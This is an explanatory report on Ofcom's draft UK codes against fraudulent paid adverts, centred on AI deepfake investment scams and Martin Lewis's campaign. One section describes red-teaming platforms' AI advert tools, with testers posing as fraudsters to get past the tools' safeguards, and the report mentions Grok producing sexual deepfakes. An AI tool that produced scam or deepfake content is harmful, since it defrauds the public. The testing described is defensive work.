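# Ofcom's fraudulent advertising duties and AI deepfake scam adverts

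## How deepfake scam adverts work and what the law says about them

A deepfake scam advert is a paid online advert that uses AI-made audio, images or video to fake a trusted person's recommendation. It usually promotes an investment, often in cryptocurrency, to get viewers to send money to criminals. These adverts appear on social networks, video platforms and search engines, alongside the legitimate adverts that fund those services.

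The main UK law on the subject is the Online Safety Act 2023 (the Act), which places safety duties on social media, search and similar services. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. Two sections of the Act will require the largest services to keep fraudulent paid-for advertisements away from their users, but only once Ofcom's codes of practice on fraudulent advertising come into force. Ofcom published drafts (the Draft Codes) on 10 July 2026, took comments until 2 October, and expects to publish its final decisions by mid-2027.

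### From the advert to the bank transfer

Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Volume 1* (2026) gives the example of Quantum AI, an unauthorised investment scheme that ran across many cloned websites, social media platforms and countries. Its promoters used fake news articles, synthetic testimonials, and deepfakes of celebrities and politicians. Ofcom relies on investigations by the consumer group Which? and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. It does not follow one victim from start to finish, so some of the steps described below come from its general evidence on fraudulent advertising.

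The fraudsters first need an account that can place adverts. They can create fake accounts in bulk, using scripts to fill in usernames, photos and contact details. They can also buy an account on an illicit market or hijack one from a real business. A hijacked account is useful because the business has already passed the platform's sign-up checks, and the hijackers sometimes charge the adverts to the business's own payment details. One way to steal such an account is with another scam advert, a paid search result that imitates an advertising platform and collects the password of anyone who tries to log in. When a platform bans the fraudsters, they open a new account or switch to one they held in reserve.

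A few operators may account for much of the volume of scam adverts. Ofcom cites a study by the security company Gen Digital, which analysed 14.5 million adverts on Meta's platforms in the EU and UK over 23 days. Ten advertisers placed 56% of the adverts that Gen Digital classed as scams. That category included shopping scams, phishing and malware, so the figure is not specific to deepfakes.

The scammers then make the deepfake, which AI has made cheap. One safety technology firm estimated that the cost of cloning a voice fell from more than $10,000 to a few dollars within a year. Using a trusted person's face leads viewers to trust a company they don't know, and the script pressures them with phrases such as "Secure your retirement", which Ofcom quotes from Which?'s work on the scheme.

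Clicking the advert opens a landing page, which might be disguised as a news report or an investment platform. Fraudsters can hide this page from the advertising service by cloaking, which means showing a harmless page to the service's review system and the scam to users. They use the scam page to ask for the user's name, email address and phone number.

The fraud can then move off the platform. In an Ofcom survey, 24% of people who had interacted with a potentially fraudulent advert said a scammer contacted them afterwards, most often by email (42%) or phone (33%). This contact seems to increase the risk of losing money, since 41% of those contacted lost money, compared with 26% of everyone who had interacted with such an advert.

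The last step is the payment, typically a bank transfer that the victim makes willingly, believing it is an investment. The banking industry calls this authorised push payment fraud, and the victim looks first to the bank for a refund. According to UK Finance, the banks' trade body, investment scams made up 38% of losses from this kind of fraud in the first half of 2025, and 96% of investment scams began online. The fraudsters contact some victims again, this time offering to help recover the money.

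### How many people lose money

Ofcom estimates that between 181,000 and 202,000 people in the UK lose money each year after engaging with a fraudulent advertisement. The estimate covers all kinds, including adverts for fake shops and miracle diet pills. Ofcom gives no separate estimate for deepfakes.

Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Annex 8* (2026) starts the calculation from the same survey. Thirty per cent of respondents said they had at some point interacted with a potentially fraudulent advert, and 26% of that group said they had lost money, or 7.8% of all respondents. Ofcom applied the 7.8% to an estimated 46.3 million to 51.6 million users, which gave 3.6 million to 4 million people who had ever lost money this way, and then divided that range by 20 years.

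The 20-year period is Ofcom's assumption, because survey respondents were not asked when the loss happened. Choosing 10 years would have doubled the annual figure. Dividing by 20 also assumes that fraudulent advertising was equally common throughout, which is unlikely because the period began before most people in the UK used social media. Ofcom says it was deliberately cautious, and the alternative methods it tried all gave larger totals. The narrow range is also a little misleading, because it reflects only the difference between two counts of users and not the uncertainty in the 7.8% or the 20 years. It is safer to read the estimate as some hundreds of thousands a year.

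The estimates of money lost are also uncertain. Ofcom puts the average loss at £1,137 and total losses at between £206 million and an upper estimate of either £222 million or £230 million a year, depending on whether one reads the annex's text or its table. The underlying calculation gives £230 million. About two-thirds of those who lost money lost under £100. Going by the shares that Ofcom published, the around a dozen survey respondents who lost £10,000 or more account for about half of all the money, so a few different answers would have changed the average a lot.

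Ofcom adds a monetary value for damage to victims' wellbeing, which it takes from research on fraud in general. That brings the annual cost to victims to between £399 million and £445 million.

### Whether people can spot them

YouGov surveyed 4,285 adults from its online panel in December 2024 for Ofcom's *Online Paid-for Advertisements Research*, which Ofcom did not publish until July 2026. Part of the survey tested whether people could recognise a false advert. One example was a sponsored post from a "UK Heating Trust" that used the name and image of Martin Lewis, the consumer finance journalist who founded the website MoneySavingExpert and does not do adverts. 23% of respondents judged the post genuine, 18% did not know, and 59% correctly said it was not.

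The survey's deepfake advert was a still image of a celebrity under arrest. Only 7% of respondents thought it was genuine, and 10% were unsure. People did worst on a non-deepfake search advert that imitated the phone company Lycamobile and showed no face, where 38% thought the advert was genuine and 24% could not decide.

Many people rejected the Lewis advert because of what they knew about him. Of those who rejected it, 56% said they thought he did not do adverts. Fewer people would reject a deepfake of someone less well known for refusing to do adverts.

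The survey is also old for such a fast-moving subject, and a crude still image is weak evidence of how people cope with current video. Ofcom's figure for how many people encounter deepfakes is no newer. In 2024, 43% of online people aged 16 and over said they had come across one in the previous six months, and 45% of that group had seen one in a scam advert. The closest thing to an update is a Which? survey of 514 UK adults in March 2026, in which half of the social media users believed they saw a deepfake video at least once a day. The two results cannot establish a trend, because Which? asked a different question and asked what people believed they had seen.

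Which? also showed each person three videos from a set of two real ones and two deepfakes. Seventy per cent got at least one wrong. Random guessing would produce at least one mistake 87.5% of the time, so people did better than chance, but not well enough to protect themselves from scams. Specialists struggled too. A deepfake detection team at Kingston University conclusively identified only three of eight fake videos, and a second expert identified as fake three videos that the Kingston team had classed as real.

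The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the UK's advertising watchdog, passes reports of scam adverts to the large platforms. According to its *A year in scams*, it received 2,589 reports of potential scams in 2025 and sent platforms 169 alerts. Ten of those alerts (6%) concerned deepfake videos, all for cryptocurrency scams. Many more of the adverts and websites appeared to use AI, such as fake news footage or portraits of company owners who do not exist.

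The ASA's low count of ten suggests that many scam adverts don't use deepfake video, but it is poor evidence of how common deepfake adverts are. The count includes only adverts that somebody recognised as scams and reported, and people are less likely to recognise a scam that uses a good deepfake.

### What counts as a fraudulent advertisement

Ofcom's *Annex 2* (2026) explains that an advert on a social network is a "fraudulent advertisement" under the Act if it is a paid-for advertisement, amounts to one of the offences in section 40, and is not user-generated content. The definition does not mention deepfakes.

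Section 236 sets two conditions for an advert to count as "paid-for". The service must receive money or something else in return for the advert, whether from the advertiser or from someone else. The advert must also be placed using systems or processes agreed between the parties to the advertising contract. The definition does not depend on how the advert looks, so users often cannot tell whether these rules cover what they are seeing.

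The offences in section 40 come from three older statutes:

- the Fraud Act 2006, including fraud by false representation;
- the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which makes it an offence to carry on regulated financial business without authorisation, to claim authorisation falsely, or to break the restrictions on financial promotions;
- the Financial Services Act 2012, which covers misleading statements and impressions about financial markets.

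Attempting, encouraging or assisting any of these also counts.

A deepfake is not a fraudulent advertisement just because it is fake. In its survey, Ofcom labelled the celebrity arrest image "not genuine" rather than a "scam" because it could not verify whether the advert behind the image was legitimate. A service may also be able to act against an advert like the one for Quantum AI without settling whether the celebrity in the video is real. If the advertiser is promoting investments without the authorisation it needs, that alone may make the advert an offence.

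The service has to treat an advert as fraudulent, even if no court has ruled on it, when the information reasonably available to the service gives reasonable grounds to infer that every element of an offence is present, including the mental element, and that no defence would succeed.

If a user uploads the same deepfake video as an unpaid post, it is user-generated content and the fraudulent advertising duties do not apply. The Act's separate duties on illegal content are likely to apply, and Ofcom's codes for those duties are already in force. No working rules currently cover the same video when a platform is paid to show it.

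A "boosted" post, which a user pays the service to show to more people, falls between the two. Ofcom leaves the service to decide in the first instance whether such a post is user-generated content, depending on the systems used to place it. A user may publish a post and pay to boost it later, or may use an advertising account to create something that only looks like a post. Viewers see the same thing either way, but different duties may apply.

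### What services must do

Section 38 requires large social networks and similar services to use proportionate systems and processes designed to prevent people from encountering fraudulent advertisements, minimise how long any such advertisement stays up, and swiftly take it down once the service learns of it from a user or in any other way. Because the duty concerns the design of systems, one scam advert that gets through does not by itself prove a breach.

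Section 39 places nearly the same duty on large search services, but what counts as the advert differs slightly. On a search service, the advert includes the landing page if the user reaches it by a single interaction, such as clicking the advert in the search results. The duty does not cover anything the user reaches after that. An innocuous search advert that leads directly to a fake investment site can therefore count as fraudulent because of the site. On a social network, the landing page is not part of the advert, although the service may still consider it when judging whether the advert is fraudulent.

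How much a service must do depends on what is proportionate. Under the Act, one of two particularly relevant factors is the nature and severity of the harm that different kinds of fraudulent advertisement could cause. An advert that might cost someone their pension would justify more effort than one for overpriced boots.

The other is how much control the service has over the placement of adverts, which varies with how it sells them. Many large platforms run the whole process themselves. The advertiser holds an account with the platform, which can check who the advertiser is and examine the advert before anyone sees it. In the open-display market, a chain of intermediaries connects the advertiser to the service. The advertiser may have registered only with a buying platform, and an automated auction picks the advert, so the service may not know in advance what it will display or who the advertiser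 is. The service has less control here, but it can choose which intermediaries to deal with and give them lists of advertisers and types of advert to block. Some of the largest services use both methods.

### Which services, and from when

The duties apply to two categories of services listed in a register that Ofcom published on the same day as the Draft Codes. Category 1 contains the largest user-to-user services, where users see content from other users. According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom publishes proposals to tackle scam adverts and improve user-to-user platform safety*, it includes Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat. Category 2A contains large search services. The government sets the thresholds in regulations, based partly on the number of users and what a service enables them to do. Every service with fraudulent advertising duties has at least 7 million monthly active users in the UK.

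These duties do not cover adverts elsewhere, which leaves a sizeable gap. In 2025 the ASA sent more than 20 alerts about scam adverts inside mobile games, over twice as many as it sent about deepfake videos. A game's operator will have no fraudulent advertising duty unless the game itself is on the register.

The codes will recommend measures for complying with the duty, and a service that adopts them will be treated as having complied. A service may use other measures, but in practice it then loses that guarantee and has to show that its alternative satisfies the Act. Departing from a code does not in itself expose a service to legal proceedings, but courts and Ofcom must take the code into account when it is relevant to a question they are deciding.

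Business Quarter's *Technology platforms face renewed fraud scrutiny* (2026) reports that the maximum fine for a breach is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure once revenue passes £180 million, so it sets the maximum for the biggest platforms.

Ofcom is now considering the responses to its consultation. The Home Office and the Treasury declared their support for the proposals on 1 December 2026, but this does not bring the duties into force. The July drafts did not include the part of the package on proactive technology, meaning automated tools that look for suspect adverts before anyone reports them. Ofcom said in July that it would consult on this part separately in autumn 2026.

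After its final decisions, Ofcom must submit the codes to the Secretary of State. The minister can direct Ofcom to change them for exceptional reasons, such as national security or public safety, and otherwise lays them before Parliament. Either House then has 40 days to reject them. If neither does, Ofcom issues the codes and they come into force 21 days later. The fraudulent advertising duties begin on the day the first relevant code comes into force.

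A service therefore cannot be in breach until at least two months after the minister lays the codes. If Ofcom takes until mid-2027 to decide, the duties are unlikely to start before the end of that summer.

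## Ofcom's case: make platforms run better checks

Ofcom does not expect any single check to protect users, because fraudsters try another method when a platform blocks one. It therefore proposes layers of checks. Checks on advertising accounts should keep many fraudsters out, and moderation and reporting should deal with the adverts that get through.

Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Summary of each section* (2026) lists 35 proposed measures across its draft codes for social networks and search services. Many build on what some platforms already do, but Ofcom says no major platform has all of them in place. Ofcom also took outside advice on good practice, and according to the Integrity Institute's *Response to Ofcom's Request for Research on Fraudulent Advertising and Account Integrity*, research by the Institute's members directly informed the drafts.

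Ofcom says platforms should give fraudulent advertising more leadership attention and more money. Their wish to maximise advertising revenue helps explain why they would need a regulator to make them run better checks. Ofcom expects that wish to deter them from removing too many legitimate adverts, but it also gives them a reason to let doubtful adverts run, since fraudulent advertisers pay too. It is also hard for outsiders to see how well each platform is doing. The services' own estimates of the share of adverts shown to users that were fraudulent ranged from close to zero to about 2%, and Ofcom redacted each company's figure.

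### Following one advert from sign-up to removal

Suppose a fraudster wants to run a deepfake in which a well-known television presenter recommends an investment platform that does not exist.

Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Volume 3* (2026) proposes account checks (measure H1), in which the platform verifies that account holders work for, or on behalf of, whoever they are advertising. It should do this before UK users can see any of a new account's adverts. The platform could send a passcode to an email address at the organisation's own domain, match the account holder's legal name to a company officer on the Companies House register, or ask the account holder to add a code to the technical settings of the organisation's website. A fraudster who claims to represent a real bank should fail these checks.

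But a fraudster who openly advertises the fake investment platform may pass, because they control its website and can add the code. H1 covers whom the account holder represents, so passing it does not show that the presenter agreed to appear in the video. Ofcom suggests that a platform could look at the first advert to work out who the advertiser is, and a famous face in that advert should arouse suspicion. The fraudster could avoid this by running an ordinary advert first and the deepfake later.

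H1 also covers checks for banned advertisers who try to return and for accounts that show signs of fraud. The platform can restrict a risky account or review its adverts before they run. It identifies these signs through measure B1, the fraud indicator assessment, which Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Volume 2* (2026) describes. The platform studies at least 12 months of evidence, including moderation results, user complaints and police referrals, to find the features that suggest fraud on its own service. It updates the assessment at least once a year and tracks new signs in between.

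Some signs of fraud may be enough on their own, such as a device that a banned advertiser has used before. Others count only in combination, such as a famous brand's logo on an advert from an account linked to a disreputable website. Most of B1's evidence comes from past fraud, so a new tactic may work for a while before the platform learns to recognise it.

The fraudster could avoid the sign-up checks by taking over an account that has already passed them. H3 recommends a security mechanism on every advertising account, which should make hijacking harder. H4 recommends an easy way for the owner to report a takeover, but this works only if the owner notices. Neither measure does much about an owner who sells the account. Accounts that existed before the codes came into force are another weak point, because Ofcom leaves each platform to set out when it will apply the H1 checks to them.

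For this advert, the most useful measure is probably H2, financial services verification. Only firms or individuals authorised by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, can issue or approve financial services advertising aimed at UK consumers, unless an exemption applies. Under H2, the platform confirms that the advertiser has the right legal permission before UK users see the advert. An unauthorised investment scheme should fail this check however convincing the deepfake is. Ofcom says the available evidence suggests that the measure will significantly reduce fraudulent adverts for financial products.

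H2 works only if the platform recognises that the advert is for a financial product. The fraudster can present it as a news story about the presenter and use cloaking to hide the investment page from reviewers. They can also pretend to be an authorised firm, in which case the platform needs to apply H1 as well, for example by sending a passcode to the firm's contact details on the FCA's register.

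If the advert goes live, the moderation measures apply. Under C1 the platform reviews any advert it has reason to suspect, and under C2 it swiftly removes any it finds fraudulent. Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Volume 4* (2026) lets the platform judge an advert by the legal test or by its own advertising rules, provided that those rules prohibit the kind of fraud it suspects. The second option makes moderation easier, because a platform that bans fake endorsements could remove the presenter's deepfake under that rule without deciding whether anyone has committed an offence.

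The remaining moderation measures concern how the platform organises this work:

- C3: written internal policies on which adverts it allows;
- C4: performance targets;
- C5: a policy on which suspected adverts to review first;
- C6: enough resources to apply the policies and meet the targets;
- C7: training and materials for moderators.

Ofcom expects a platform to remove a fraudulent advert as quickly as is feasible for the service and the advert, but it sets no deadline. Each platform also chooses its own targets for speed and accuracy, so two platforms could both follow the code and take very different times to remove the same deepfake.

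A viewer may report the advert before the platform suspects it. Under D3, the platform should treat that complaint as a reason to suspect fraud unless the complaint is manifestly unfounded. D7 adds a dedicated reporting channel for trusted flaggers, which are expert bodies, such as police forces and regulators, whose reports deserve particular attention.

Measure E1 would help those experts to find adverts. Each platform would publish a searchable library of the adverts it shows to UK users, and keep each advert there for a year after it last ran. An investigator who had found one copy of the deepfake could look for others by account name or exact phrase. The library would also show an account's previous names, which could reveal that it has changed hands. However, Ofcom's minimum search functions cover keywords, phrases and accounts but not searching by image, so an investigator might miss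 copies of the video that run under different text. All of these reporting measures also depend on somebody seeing the advert, by which time other viewers may have sent money.

Under H5, Ofcom recommends that the platform ban the account holder once it has established the fraud, and take reasonable steps to keep them out. A fraudster with other accounts will try again, but the platform can use what it learned from the banned account in its next checks. A business that loses its account because of a hijacker can appeal under measures J1 to J4.

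### Testing the platforms' own AI tools

Some platforms offer advertisers AI tools that can write, illustrate, voice or animate an advert. Measure F1 covers any such tool that creates new content, or substantially changes existing content, in response to a prompt. Ofcom wants the platform to find out whether and how someone could use the tool to make a fraudulent advert.

The platform should test the tool before launch, again as soon as reasonably practicable afterwards, and then at regular intervals for as long as advertisers use it. One suitable method is red teaming, in which testers act like fraudsters and try to make the tool produce a scam. They should record measures of risk, such as how many fraudulent adverts the tool produced and which tricks got past its safeguards.

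If the testers find a weakness, the platform should take appropriate steps to fix or reduce it. For a tool that will depict well-known public figures, that might mean filtering both prompts and outputs. The platform should keep a log of the tests, findings and decisions for at least three years, and the people who develop or oversee the tool should consult it. The test results also feed into the fraud indicator assessment and the annual review by the platform's most senior governance body. Ofcom sets no maximum failure rate. It mentions pausing a tool as one possible response to a serious risk, but leaves the decision to the platform.

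Testing is cheap for companies of this size. Ofcom estimates that building a test system for one text-and-image tool and running a first test with about 500 hostile prompts would cost between £27,100 and £160,000. Each later test would cost between £3,400 and £26,100. There is less evidence that testing works. Ofcom cites an internal evaluation published by Microsoft, in which repeated red teaming and fixes reduced the harmful content from one AI model by an average of 75%. That figure covers harmful content in general, so it is a poor guide to how many scam adverts F1 would prevent.

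Some platforms told Ofcom that their AI tools were not a risk factor for fraudulent advertising, given their existing controls. Ofcom provisionally disagrees. One company had told Ofcom that it restricted some campaigns for fraud-related reasons, and that advertisers had made those campaigns partly with its AI tool. This shows that suspected fraudsters use such tools, but not that the tool produced the deceptive part of the adverts.

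A more serious objection is that fraudsters don't need the platform's tool. If a fraudster makes the deepfake of the presenter elsewhere and uploads the finished video, F1 doesn't apply. Advertisers told Ofcom that they also use outside products such as ChatGPT and Canva, which F1 doesn't cover. F1 also doesn't cover a general-purpose AI tool that the platform offers to all its users for other kinds of content.

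Ofcom links this limit to the Act, whose duties concern paid-for adverts on the listed services. It also has a practical reason to single out the platforms' own tools, which are often part of placing an advert. Some advertisers said that platforms select these tools by default, and one described producing an advert with 100 variations in about five minutes. A fraudster working that fast could flood a platform with slightly different scams. For adverts made elsewhere, Ofcom relies on the other layers, most of which apply however the fraudster made the advert.

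This is a reasonable defence of F1 as one measure among many, but F1 would probably do little against celebrity deepfakes. A fraudster who can clone a voice for a few dollars has no reason to use a tool that the platform controls. Stopping the finished video depends mainly on H1, H2 and whatever system the platform uses to detect suspicious adverts.

### The missing measure on detection

Much of the package depends on proactive technology, but the July drafts left out the measure recommending it. C1 applies only once a platform has a reason to suspect an advert, and Ofcom says platforms should not rely on user reports alone to identify suspicious adverts. Users often fail to recognise fraudulent adverts, and the largest services carry too many adverts for people to check by hand. Many large platforms already use automated detection, and at many of them it finds most of the fraudulent adverts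 they remove. Measures G1 and G2 recommend only that platforms clearly describe any such technology in their terms of service or public statements.

Ofcom left the measure out because it was already deciding on a similar one for user-generated content. Its June 2025 consultation on Additional Safety Measures included proposals to use proactive technology to find illegal user-generated content, such as fraud. Ofcom planned to publish its decisions in autumn 2026 and to consult on the equivalent measure for adverts that same autumn, so that the two policies would be consistent. That makes sense, since a fraudster can use the same deepfake in an advert and in an ordinary post.

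But the delay makes the package hard to judge. The July drafts do not settle whether a platform should scan every advert before it runs, how accurate the tools must be, or what should happen to legitimate adverts flagged by mistake. These details matter for the presenter's deepfake because a platform that scans adverts before publication could stop it before anyone sees it. Ofcom counts the proactive technology measure among the proposals that it says would make platforms better at detecting fraud, but it had not yet set that measure out.

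### When an intermediary places the advert

Measure K1 covers adverts that reach a platform through the open-display market, where the platform has less control. If that prevents it from applying another measure, it should use "all reasonable endeavours" to put in place the closest possible version.

Ofcom interprets this as taking every reasonable step within the platform's power, except those that would be commercially or financially unreasonable. A step can be reasonable even if it reduces the platform's revenue. For account checks, the platform could require the intermediary that supplies its adverts to accept only advertisers whose identity and role have been verified. For moderation, it could require the intermediary to review adverts that users report and stop them from appearing again.

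Ofcom argues that without K1, a platform that lacked control could count as following the codes while doing nothing to protect users. Fraudsters would also have an incentive to move their adverts to the less protected route. But the intermediaries have no duties of their own under the codes, so how well K1 works depends on the platform's influence over them. Ofcom has also chosen not to define "insufficient control", leaving that judgement to the platform. The platform must record which measures it could not apply, why, and what it did instead.

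This softer standard applies separately to each measure and each route by which adverts arrive, so a platform can't use it for adverts it sells through its own system. A platform that hires a contractor to moderate adverts remains fully responsible for the result. K1 does not apply to the testing of AI tools. Ofcom expects platforms to need the softer standard only occasionally, because the large majority of the services it questioned sell adverts through their own systems, though some also use intermediaries.

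### Whether the package would pay for itself

Ofcom estimates that the package would cost each service between £15 million and £45 million over ten years, after discounting future costs. The first year would cost from about £500,000 to £4 million, and each later year from £2 million to more than £5.5 million.

To estimate the benefits, Ofcom starts with the annual cost to victims of £399 million to £445 million. It then adds costs to businesses, the public sector and society, for a total of £726 million to £809 million a year. If the codes reduced that harm by 10% to 30%, the benefit would be £600 million to £2 billion over ten years.

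The 10% to 30% is an assumption. Ofcom did not derive it from a trial or from the record of platforms that already use some of the measures. It is therefore more informative to ask how small the reduction could be before the costs exceeded the benefits. Ofcom's upper estimate of the harm comes to £6.7 billion over ten years, and the same method gives about £6 billion for the lower one. The answer then depends on how many services have to pay:

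| Services paying | Total cost over ten years | Share of harm the codes must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | £75m to £225m | about 1% to 4% |
| 10 | £150m to £450m | about 2% to 7% |
| 20 | £300m to £900m | about 4% to 15% |

If the codes prevented only 10% of the harm, the package would still pay for itself with up to 13 services at the highest cost per service, or up to 40 at the lowest.

These cost estimates may be too high, because Ofcom mostly assumed that services would start from scratch, when many already have similar systems. Services can also use the same staff and data for several measures. The estimates may also be too low, because Ofcom could not quantify everything. It left out the running costs of reviewing and removing adverts, which it says could be substantial, and the cost of the future measure on proactive technology. The totals also exclude the time that honest advertisers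 would spend on checks and the sales they would lose when a platform blocked them by mistake.

The benefits are even less certain. Ofcom took the share for wider costs from government research on fraud of all kinds. Those costs include what businesses and the police spend on preventing and investigating fraud, which would not necessarily fall by 10% if a tenth of scam adverts disappeared. If only the harm to victims is counted, ten services would have to prevent about 4% to 14% of it to cover their costs. However, that estimate of harm is cautious, and spreading victims' losses over 10 years instead of 20 would roughly halve the required reduction.

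The package therefore does not need to work very well to justify its cost. The main risk to that conclusion is that fraudsters move to unpaid posts, or to websites and games outside the register. Victims could then lose nearly as much money even if platforms removed many more fraudulent adverts. Ofcom accepts that it cannot prevent all such displacement, and it does not allow for it separately in its estimate of the benefits.

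## Martin Lewis and consumer groups: the rules are late and too weak

Martin Lewis and Which? agree with Ofcom that platforms need better checks, and both campaigned for the law that will require them. They object that the duty on paid adverts has still not taken effect, years after Parliament created it. Both want tough enforcement, and Lewis also wants a person to check every advert before it runs.

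### Why fraudsters use Lewis's face

Lewis founded MoneySavingExpert in 2003. *Martin Lewis says Meta scam ads stealing his name* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that his live ITV show averages 2.5 million viewers and the site's weekly email has about 9.5 million subscribers. Many people follow his advice about money, so a fraudster who uses his face doesn't have to build trust from nothing. The City of London Police found that victims of investment frauds using his name in 2024 were aged 31 to 93, and that 68% of cases targeted people aged 60 or over. The force suggested that this age group knows him from daytime television.

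Lewis thinks criminals collect data on which celebrities attract the most clicks and payments, then keep using the ones that work. This is a guess, but it fits the way the same few faces recur. Greeves (2024), in *Warning*, analysed scams reported to Action Fraud, then the national fraud reporting service, in 2022 and 2023. Lewis, Taylor Swift and Elon Musk accounted for 68% of the 3,551 mentions of public figures, and Lewis alone for 32%. Victims reported losing more than £20 million over the two years to scams featuring him, including one loss of £500,000.

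These counts are rough. MoneySavingExpert asked people on social media which celebrities they had seen in scam adverts, and Action Fraud supplied data on the 165 names they gave. Action Fraud warned that the results might include some unrelated reports and miss some related ones.

### What the 44% figure counts

After Lewis appeared on ITV's *This Morning* on 9 June 2026, *This Morning star Martin Lewis launches furious on-air rant about deepfakes* (Carter, 2026) reported that he had featured in 44% of "all scam ads". The figure comes from a City of London Police press release of 8 April 2025, but the police were not counting adverts.

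Action Fraud received 25,843 reports of investment fraud in 2024, including 537 in which fraudsters impersonated public figures. Lewis's identity was the most commonly used, at 44%, followed by Musk's at 40%. Lewis's share is about 236 reports, or just under 1% of all the investment fraud reports.

Lewis, at 44%, is therefore the most impersonated person in a small group of reports. That figure doesn't measure the share of scam adverts that show his face, because one advert might produce dozens of reports or none, and the police figures leave out other frauds, such as fake shops. The 1% is no better an estimate, since many victims never report a fraud and those who do may not mention the celebrity. Tobitt gives the 44% with its base of 537, but says all of those reports relate to adverts, which the police did not say.

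The same problem affects Lewis's statement in April 2026 that the adverts were "worse than ever". The two available counts can't be compared to show a trend, because Greeves counted 1,151 mentions of him over two years in scams of every kind, while the police figures, which imply about 236 reports in one year, cover only investment fraud. *Big Tech must tackle scam ads or face fines* (Lipson, 2026) reports that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told Which? that scam adverts on its platforms had fallen by more than 50%. Lewis and Meta could both be right, because his point was partly about the quality of the adverts, which now include deepfake videos of him.

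### The lawsuit and the fight over the Bill

Lewis sued Facebook for defamation in April 2018, after more than 1,000 scam adverts using his name or image had appeared on the site in a year. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Martin Lewis and Facebook settle scam ads defamation claim* explains that he chose to sue Facebook, as the publisher, rather than the advertisers. To win, he would have had to show that the adverts had caused, or were likely to cause, serious harm to his reputation, and that Facebook was liable for them.

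No court decided either point, because the two sides settled on 23 January 2019. *Martin Lewis settles lawsuit as Facebook agrees to donate £3m* (Mason, 2019) sets out the terms. Facebook paid Lewis's legal costs and promised £3 million (£2.5 million in cash and £500,000 in Facebook advertising) to a new anti-scam project at the charity Citizens Advice. It also agreed to build a tool for UK users to report scam adverts and to have a dedicated team handle the reports. Lewis said at the time that the donation was far more than he could have won in court.

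The tool arrived later that year. Users could open a menu in the corner of an advert and send a detailed scam report to trained staff, according to Press Gazette's *Money Saving Expert Martin Lewis celebrates launch of new services*. It works only after somebody has spotted the scam. On *This Morning* in 2026, Lewis said he had thought the tool would work but that "it hasn't worked". He gave no figures for how many adverts it had removed.

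By then Lewis was campaigning for legislation. The government's first draft of the Online Safety Bill, in 2021, did not cover paid scam adverts. MoneySavingExpert and Lewis's charity, the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, were among 13 organisations that objected, according to the site's *Martin Lewis and MSE renewing calls for Government action*. The wider coalition included Which?, the City of London Police and UK Finance, whose member banks stood to benefit if platforms stopped more fraud.

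Lewis and Rocio Concha of Which? gave evidence to the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill on 18 October 2021 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). The committee heard that a lot of the fraud was in paid-for advertising, so a law that dealt only with users' posts would miss it. Lewis also organised an open letter from 14 celebrities whose names scammers had used. He sent a van displaying fake adverts around Westminster to make the point that nobody would be allowed to put them on a billboard.

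The minister responsible for the Bill said legal advice prevented it from covering paid adverts. Lewis and Which? wrote to ask her to share the advice, according to MoneySavingExpert's *MSE and Which? urge minister to share 'legal advice'*. MoneySavingExpert's *Martin Lewis pleads with Government to 'heed the call'* (2021) reports that on 14 December 2021 the committee sided with the campaigners and recommended including paid adverts.

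The government gave way in March 2022. MoneySavingExpert (2022) welcomed the change but said the Bill still appeared to leave out display advertising on third-party websites. At first, the Bill also required search engines only to "minimise" fraudulent adverts, while social networks had to prevent them. Which? drafted an amendment to give both the same duty. Lewis backed it (Flanders, 2022), and the government made the change later that year. Even so, Lewis told MPs that the plans would not be "a panacea" (The Independent, *UK still 'long way' from ending scam adverts, Martin Lewis tells MPs*).

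Deepfakes of Lewis reached Facebook before the Bill became law. Which? said that one such advert highlighted "the added dangers posed by AI" and that the Bill was desperately needed. The Independent reports that in August 2023 Des Healey, a 60-year-old from Brighton who became a victim of cryptocurrency fraud, saw a Facebook video in which Lewis and Musk appeared to praise a bitcoin scheme.

### How the duties came to be so late

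The Act became law on 26 October 2023. The table shows how the expected date for draft codes changed after that. It draws on Ofcom's *Call for evidence* (2024), Greeves, MoneySavingExpert's *Major win in MSE and Martin Lewis campaign to fight scam ads* and a parliamentary answer by the junior technology minister, Narayan (2026), in *Internet*.

| Date | What happened | When people expected the draft codes |
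|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2024 | Ofcom asked for evidence | 2025 |
| 9 July 2024 | Lewis criticised the wait | Early 2025, with the duties in force in 2026 |
| October 2024 | Ofcom announced a delay | Early 2026 at the latest |
| 24 April 2026 | The minister answered a question in Parliament | Summer 2026 |
| 10 July 2026 | Ofcom published the drafts and the register | |

The drafts came out more than a year after the date Lewis gave in 2024, and some months after Ofcom's revised deadline. Final decisions are due by mid-2027, so the duties will probably start about four years after the Act became law. Lipson wrote in July 2026 that the Act had passed more than three years earlier, a slight overstatement, since it had been two years and nine months.

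MoneySavingExpert attributes the October 2024 delay partly to that year's general election. Another cause was the register, which Ofcom had to publish before the duties could start, as the then minister Clark (2025) explained in *Internet*. Ofcom could not compile it until the government set the thresholds in regulations in 2025. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, then challenged those regulations in the High Court because it feared that Wikipedia would fall into Category 1. It lost in August 2025, but the case had left the thresholds in doubt for several months.

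That explains the late register better than it explains the late drafts. In December 2025, seven months before the register existed, Ofcom published draft guidance on registered services' duties concerning deceased children's accounts, so the lack of a register did not always stop it from consulting. The fraudulent advertising codes are a much bigger job, and knowing which companies would have to follow them probably helped, but Ofcom may have been able to start earlier.

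### What Lewis asked for and what ministers replied

On 19 May 2026 Lewis and Anabel Hoult, the chief executive of Which?, wrote to the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer. White (2026), in *Martin Lewis*, prints the letter. Starmer had threatened action against the social network X after its AI chatbot, Grok, produced sexual deepfakes. He had said companies that profit from harm and abuse "lose the right to self-regulate". Lewis and Hoult asked why the government did not apply the same principle to scam adverts. They wanted the government to instruct Ofcom to deliver the codes as soon as possible, and to make sure that Ofcom enforced them robustly. They also wanted the government to explain how it would hold platforms to account until the codes were delivered.

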